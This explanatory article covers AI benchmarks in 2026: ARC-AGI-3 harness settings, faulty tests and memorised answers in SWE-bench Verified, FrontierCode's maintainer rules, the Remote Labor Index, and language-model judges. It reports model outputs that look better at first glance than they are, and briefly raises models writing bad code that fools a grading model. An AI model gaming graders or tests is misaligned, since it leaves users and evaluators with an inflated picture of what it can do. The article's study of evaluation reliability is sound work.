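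Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two weeks earlier. It finished five games that no model had finished before, four of them at or above the human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. After GPT-5.6 came out in July, the newsletter writer Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* to predict that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Saturation took eight weeks in the Provider Adapter harness but had not happened in the Standard harness by early December.

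### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts at the ARC games and saw that it thought for a long time before each move but still made little progress. OpenAI traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness.

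First, the harness discarded the hidden reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol generates before each reply. On the next turn, the model had access to its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not to the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again after every move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell and no other text, the history could hold at most 42 screens. In a game lasting hundreds of moves, the history would no longer include the early levels, where the model had worked out what the controls did.

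OpenAI rebuilt the test on its Responses API, the newer of its two developer interfaces, which lets a request refer back to the previous one and so keeps the hidden reasoning available. OpenAI then replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. ChatGPT and Codex use both settings.

On the 25 public games, the two changes together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced a sixth as much output, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

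OpenAI did not report a score for either setting alone, so the experiment can't show which one helped more. OpenAI was also testing its own product, on games that anyone can study. In its September tests, ARC Prize found a large effect from the same two features on the semi-private games, which is stronger evidence.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* misleadingly compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% from the experiment with Opus 5's 30.2%. The first score is for the public games and the second is for the semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.7 times as much on the public games as on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 more than three times as much. Dividing 38.3% by 1.7 gives a semi-private estimate of about 22%, well below Opus 5's score. This estimate is rough because the ratio could shrink as scores rise, but the published figures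 did not support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as the harder set and predicts that models will score higher on the semi-private ones. This contradicts ARC Prize's statements in June and both models' results.

### Which settings Chollet allows

According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that ARC Prize would still exclude any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. It would accept general-purpose settings if the company offered them to all its API customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt had described much the same rule in the spring. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue", because companies offer different settings, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

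Even the official July scores may not have come from equal conditions. The Decoder reported that one disputed point was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

Chollet's rule is harder to apply to software that combines general tools with some adaptation to the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that gave Opus 5 ordinary tools for searching files and running scripts. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games and completed every level. The tools are general, but the program around them saves each board to a file, keeps a log of the game and requires moves in ARC's notation. Strands Agents contrasted its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but here again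 the first score is for public games and the second for semi-private ones. Strands Agents also reported that Nvidia had reached 100% with Opus 5 in another harness.

By Chollet's wording, the Strands harness contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. But every harness, including ARC Prize's own, has to pass moves to the game in the right form, so deciding how much adaptation is too much takes judgement.

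In September, ARC Prize decided to publish results from both of its harnesses. It kept the Standard harness because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter harness is meant to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

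Neither harness exactly matches the conditions human testers had. The testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which is closer to the Provider Adapter harness. But they had no scratch pad, while a model can write itself exact notes in either harness.

ARC Prize's policy is to label each result clearly, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. But the separate results table has a single unlabelled column for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% appear as if they came from the same test.

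### How much came from the model and how much from the harness

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is the clearest evidence that the models themselves had improved.

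The new model's share of the 92-point rise from 7.8% to 99.9% depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the harness first. If the model changes first, it adds 55 points and the harness adds 37. Changing the harness first requires GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games with retained reasoning and compaction, but OpenAI reported only its score on the public games, 38.3%. If its semi-private score would have been no higher, the harness adds at most about 30 points and the new model at least 62. The new model would then account for more than half of the rise in either order.

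A larger budget may have helped too. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5's run cost about that much. After Opus 4.8 went over the limit, ARC Prize announced a maximum cost for each game. But each of the 12 runs it published for GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had held GPT-5.6 Sol to the lower limit, the older model might have had less chance to recover from a bad start.

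The 12 runs cover six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The table gives the average cost per game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $740 | $342 |
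| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $905 | $426 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting hardly mattered. The 99.9% is the best of six scores, and ARC Prize runs each setting only once. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is less than the 1.8 points one game is worth. In the Standard harness, more effort usually raised the score and often lowered the cost, because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns.

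The exception is that Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize did not explain this. Without hidden reasoning, a model may do more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it might do that reasoning in hidden messages and lose it after every move.

The same row of the table bears on the two settings in OpenAI's experiment. With effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" switches off hidden reasoning, the harness had almost no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain would have come from how it handles a long history. Retained reasoning may matter more at higher effort settings.

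The Provider Adapter harness was also faster. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 of 480 combinations of game and effort setting in both harnesses. ARC Prize found that on those 167, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only players who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. Its score understates that lead because each level's score is capped at 115%, while finishing in half the baseline number of moves would otherwise earn 400%.

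These figures measure the number of moves in the game, not the amount of thinking. A person can press a key just to see what happens in almost no time, while a model may think at length before each move. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, which is what ARC Prize wanted to measure, but the result doesn't show that it needed less time or computation.

ARC Prize found that frontier models tended either to fail to understand a level or to finish it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep using far more moves than people even after they could solve the games. If this is generally true, the squared penalty for extra moves contributed less to the sudden rise in scores than its critics supposed, because the score of a model that goes straight from failing a level to solving it efficiently would also jump under a linear penalty.

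The replays also show that Astra kept track of games using its own shorthand for objects, controls and plans. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In wa30, Astra noted that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

Such notes are most useful in the Standard harness, where they are the only record a model keeps of its thinking. Opus 5 had already expressed some games as algebra in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. ARC Prize did not test whether the notation caused the higher scores, for example by comparing Astra's results with and without permission to use shorthand.

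ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in the Duke team's PRO-LONG harness. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code.

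People were still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $342 per game, about 27 times as much. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. That figure is a poor comparison with the price of an AI service, which also covers hardware, staff and training the model.

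### Whether companies trained for the games

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder suggested that targeted training might explain part of the model's gain. The company could have collected attempts at similar puzzles, had people mark the useful moves and the recoveries from mistakes, and rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. Anthropic had not explained the improvement. GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after the games did, so targeted training could also have contributed to its score.

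Guanghan Ning looked for signs of such training with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on interactive puzzle games.

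Kamradt replied that one poor result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. A handful of puzzles is too little evidence to be conclusive, but a model that can state the rules before trying anything must be relying on familiarity with similar games.

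Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, also suggests that Astra's gains were uneven. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on the index, the same as the model it replaced. Its ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness, however, had risen by 55 points. OpenAI could have produced this pattern by improving one kind of skill, whether it was aiming at the games or at agents that do long tasks. Some tests in the index may also have had little room left for higher scores.

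ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games secret, which makes it hard for a model to memorise solutions, but it still has to send the games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some leakage is possible. Its results table for June to November 2026 has 19 entries with ARC-AGI-3 scores, and GPT-6 Astra alone played the games in at least 12 runs.

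ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private games. If the gap between the scores shrinks over time, the semi-private games may have leaked. This check stops working when both scores approach 100%, because the gap then shrinks even without a leak.

The 2026 competition provides better evidence that a system can do well without leaked games. The winner scored 72.56% on the private games, which ARC Prize does not send to model companies, and entries had no internet access. But the entrants had designed their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so practice with the format could still explain frontier models' scores.

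Training on similar games is also less of a shortcut than training on the older grid puzzles was. The semi-private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so a model can't just replay a solution it has learned. It could learn general habits, such as trying each control once and writing down the effect, which would also help with unfamiliar software. Training may therefore have taught models some of the skill that ARC Prize set out to measure, though it is unclear how far that skill carries over to tasks that look nothing like these games.

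### The results of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize released the results of its annual competition, along with new scores for frontier models. The table below combines Faisal's figures with ARC Prize's. The results table doesn't list the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. It must differ from the one that produced 81.2%, and is presumably the Provider Adapter harness.

| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
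|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

The Provider Adapter scores are now too close together to show much about which model is better. The Standard scores still span more than 30 points and rank the models differently, with Fable first. They partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself. In the spring, GPT and Gemini models tended to leave their thinking out of their replies, and they still lose more than Fable does without their makers' memory features. The Standard ranking is therefore not very helpful for choosing a model to use with those features.

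Many models outside the leading group still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 in autumn 2026. In October, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. All three had scored above 57% on ARC-AGI-2, and Inkling 2 Small had reached 81.7%, so skill at the older puzzles was not enough for ARC-AGI-3's games. xAI's Grok 4.7, released in September, scored 10.05%.

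Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, among 4,923 teams. The Fields Model Initiative, which won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second, 1.40 points behind, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nvidia's team was almost 12 points further back. No one won the $700,000 grand prize.

An earlier Tufa Labs entry won a prize halfway through the contest. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, that played by writing and running Python. The model could view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region. The entry dropped old messages, much as the official harness had done with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this may have done less harm because the model could keep information in Python variables.

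The Tufa Labs team credited its gains to images and better underlying models, and found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. The entry in third place at the halfway point included a system for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but its best run had that system switched off. The entrants reported these findings themselves, and only controlled comparisons could confirm them. They fit the pattern in the official results, where a better model raised scores a great deal and simple access to its own history accounted for much of the remaining gain.

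### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The organization replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year, partly because each model it tests further exposes the hidden tasks. According to Faisal, the new benchmark will target what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. *TheoPhysEval* had described a similar gap in physics.

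In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize acknowledged that the games are limited. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a program can easily score them by checking whether the player has finished a level and counting the moves. ARC Prize was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. An open-ended task has no level to finish, so ARC Prize will need either problems in which a new idea leads to a result that a program can verify, or a different way to judge the answers.

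## Coding and paid work: scores that depend on who judges the result

Judging whether work is good enough to use is much harder than scoring a game, and benchmark designers have tried several methods. For coding, SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, while FrontierCode uses rules written by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified and 29% on the hardest part of FrontierCode. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which cover other paid work, people compare a model's work with a professional's.

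### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) filed with one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. A program then applies the change and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set already passes on the old code and checks that the change hasn't broken the features those tests cover. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if its change passes all of them.

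The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and many of its problem descriptions were too vague, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon made the score a standard part of their model launches.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the test problems had caused the slow progress.

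### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In 26 other problems, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, a human programmer had fixed three issues with a single change, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three. The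 last seven problems had other faults.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. Even so, 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%, which would explain why progress had slowed near 81%.

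Models have since passed that level. Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Anthropic ran all 500 problems, Fable 5 failed 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty. A model can sometimes pass such a problem by guessing an unstated requirement from the project's conventions, or because it has memorized the original fix.

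OpenAI found evidence that models remembered some of the problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

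GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked its questions, although OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The audit also does not show how many points memory added to any model's score. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, but a model that had become better at programming would also have scored higher. The evidence makes a high score hard to interpret, but it does not show that coding ability had stopped improving.

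OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the designers chose code under licences that discourage companies from training on it, along with private code from start-ups. At launch, the top models scored about 23% on the public part, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

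### Maintainers reviewed changes that had passed

Automatic tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 265 changes that had passed the tests, written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

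METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers disagree. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 50%.

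After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. The 68% is based on only 47 fixes, so the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing cleaner code, which the automatic tests could not detect.

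METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the work. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automatic tests. The tests had rejected a change that the maintainers would merge on only one of those issues. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because the two groups counted different things. OpenAI's engineers called a problem faulty if its tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR counted only cases in which the tests had rejected an acceptable solution written by a model. OpenAI also concentrated on the problems that models found hardest, and METR's sample of 27 issues is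 so small that the true share of issues with wrongly rejected changes could be almost 20%.

### FrontierCode's acceptance rules

In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark that scores code changes by a maintainer's standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

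For each task, the maintainers list the criteria a change should meet and mark some as blockers, which a change must meet for them to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Software and a language model grade the models' submissions, which the maintainers do not read. The software runs the tests and checks that the change stays within its proper scope, and the language model judges matters such as readability. A language model can also adapt the tests to a solution that uses different function names, which would prevent the `get_annotation` problem. Models must also write their own tests, which the software runs on the old code to make sure they fail there, because a test that passes on code with the bug cannot detect it.

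In one example from Lu and colleagues, the task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. FrontierCode gives no second attempt, although a reviewer could have asked for the correction in one sentence and the model could probably have made it in seconds.

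On FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, a subset called Diamond. If each task counts equally, it scored about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Someone could truthfully report its FrontierCode score as 13% or 52%, and readers would get very different ideas of its ability. Fable 5's 29.3%, published the same month, is a Diamond score.

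### FrontierCode 2.0

Four months later, Cognition released a harder version. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and that the tasks have 43% more blockers. The extra blockers can lower scores a great deal, because failing one gives a score of zero. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, it would meet all of them 60% of the time on a task with ten blockers and 49% of the time on a task with 14.

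| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |

The weaker models' scores fell the most. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 32.4%.

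The share of Fable 5.2's changes that maintainers would merge may be higher than its score of 49.1%. An acceptable change can earn at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of the model's attempts must have cleared every blocker. If those attempts earned 85% on average, they made up about 58% of the total.

The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply in everyday work. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in the merged versions. METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes. No human programmers have a published score on FrontierCode 2.0, so its maximum score of 100% represents an ideal rather than measured human performance.

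### Why the coding scores differ

METR's study gives the clearest evidence of how the standard of acceptance affects scores. Maintainers and automatic tests judged the same changes, from the same models on the same tasks, so the 24-point difference must come from the judging. Fable 5's scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierCode Diamond were 66 points apart, so the harder tasks probably account for much of that larger gap. The two comparisons used different models, however, so one gap can't simply be subtracted from the other.

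The size of the change seems to affect scores less than the amount of guidance does. In METR's sample, the original fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and FrontierCode's tasks usually require more. But models also did worse on the first FrontierCode than on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, whose solutions are longer. FrontierCode's task descriptions are only a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

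Models have improved quickly by the stricter standard too. Fable 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on FrontierCode Diamond, and Fable 5.2 gained almost 17 points over Fable 5.1 on the newer version. Between those two gains, Cognition replaced the tasks, which kept the best published score below 50%. Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Verified is only 5 points below the maximum, so almost any progress on FrontierCode now narrows the gap between scores on the two benchmarks. It is less clear whether maintainers' opinions of the models' everyday work have improved as fast. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but that evidence nearly disappeared when it left out GPT-5, the only model that had not led the benchmark at its release.

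### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Much paid work produces something that no automatic test can check, such as an advertisement or a floor plan. In OpenAI's GDPval, specialists write tasks from their own professions, and experts then compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI considers this approach expensive but increasingly necessary. Because the specialists write the tasks privately, the tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data.

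The Remote Labor Index consists of whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. The 240 projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork and were worth about $144,000 in total, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. They include animation, architecture, music and product design, and the finished work comes in dozens of file types. The designers left out projects that involve talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

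Three reviewers vote on each project. Each sees the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the model's work, and decides whether the model's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model succeeds.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have more similar standards than their descriptions suggest. Both compare a model's work with a professional's and give the model credit for equalling it. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the professional's, which may make them judge the model's more harshly. Even so, low scores on the Remote Labor Index probably result more from the projects than from the rule for comparing the work.

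Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Models failed almost every project at launch, so reviewers could agree this often by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers agree about borderline work.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Reviewers judged 46% of the failures to be poor in quality, often childlike, and 36% to be incomplete, and some were both. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

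By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be chance, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the reviewers could finish.

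Some of the rise came from better test conditions. At launch, each model could spend up to $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The models could also work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised their work and sent it back for revision. The older scores come from the older setup, so these figures don't show how much the models alone improved.

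The Center for AI Safety gives examples of the remaining failures. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

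The file types a project requires and the software needed to produce them are more likely to explain these results than the length of the task. A model can write a report as text, but to design a ring it has to operate a 3D program and notice when the result looks wrong. Models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken the freelancer a long time as on short ones, and perhaps slightly more often. This finding is uncertain because there were few successes, but it fits the individual cases. Models can write a program in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

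### When a model is the judge

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with a model that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as human reviewers had, and then used it to judge the work of two newer models.

| Model | Human reviewers (%) | Automatic judge (%) |
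|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order but more than doubled the scores of the new ones. Newer models make work that looks better at first glance, and a judge has to use professional software to find its flaws. For example, only someone who opens the 3D model can tell that the bathroom picture is fake. An automatic judge that matched human opinion on last year's models can therefore score newer models too high, even though the judge hasn't changed. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, where its automatic grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

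FrontierCode also uses a language model for some of its grading. The risk there is probably smaller, because the judge reads code, which models handle well, and ordinary tests check most of the correctness. Lu and colleagues had each task's writer try to pass it with deliberately bad solutions, and they tightened the rules when one passed. But scores could still rise if models start writing bad code in a new way that looks good to the judge.

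### Office work in autumn 2026

The July results predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2. Epoch AI has since tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

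A model can earn two-thirds of the points for work that an employer would reject. For example, a grader who gives partial credit might award 70% to a research plan with a clear question, a sensible method and a realistic budget, but a manager could not use the plan if it relied on data that do not exist. The time needed to repair the work also matters, but neither a percentage of points nor a pass-or-fail grade measures it. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index counts a project that needs ten minutes of correction as a failure, just like one that someone has to start again, even though the first would save many hours for a freelancer using the model as an assistant.

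## Placing all benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty

In summer 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, 29% on the hardest part of FrontierCode and 16% on the Remote Labor Index. A single general ability could explain all three scores if some benchmarks are harder than others, just as a student may get full marks in arithmetic and fail calculus only because calculus is harder. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale.

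### How ability and difficulty produce a score

The formula gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, and it depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If the items are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can solve one can usually solve the rest.

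Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1 and can't be passed by guessing. The easy one has a difficulty of −3 and the hard one a difficulty of 5.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy test (%) | Score on the hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 99.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 95.3 |

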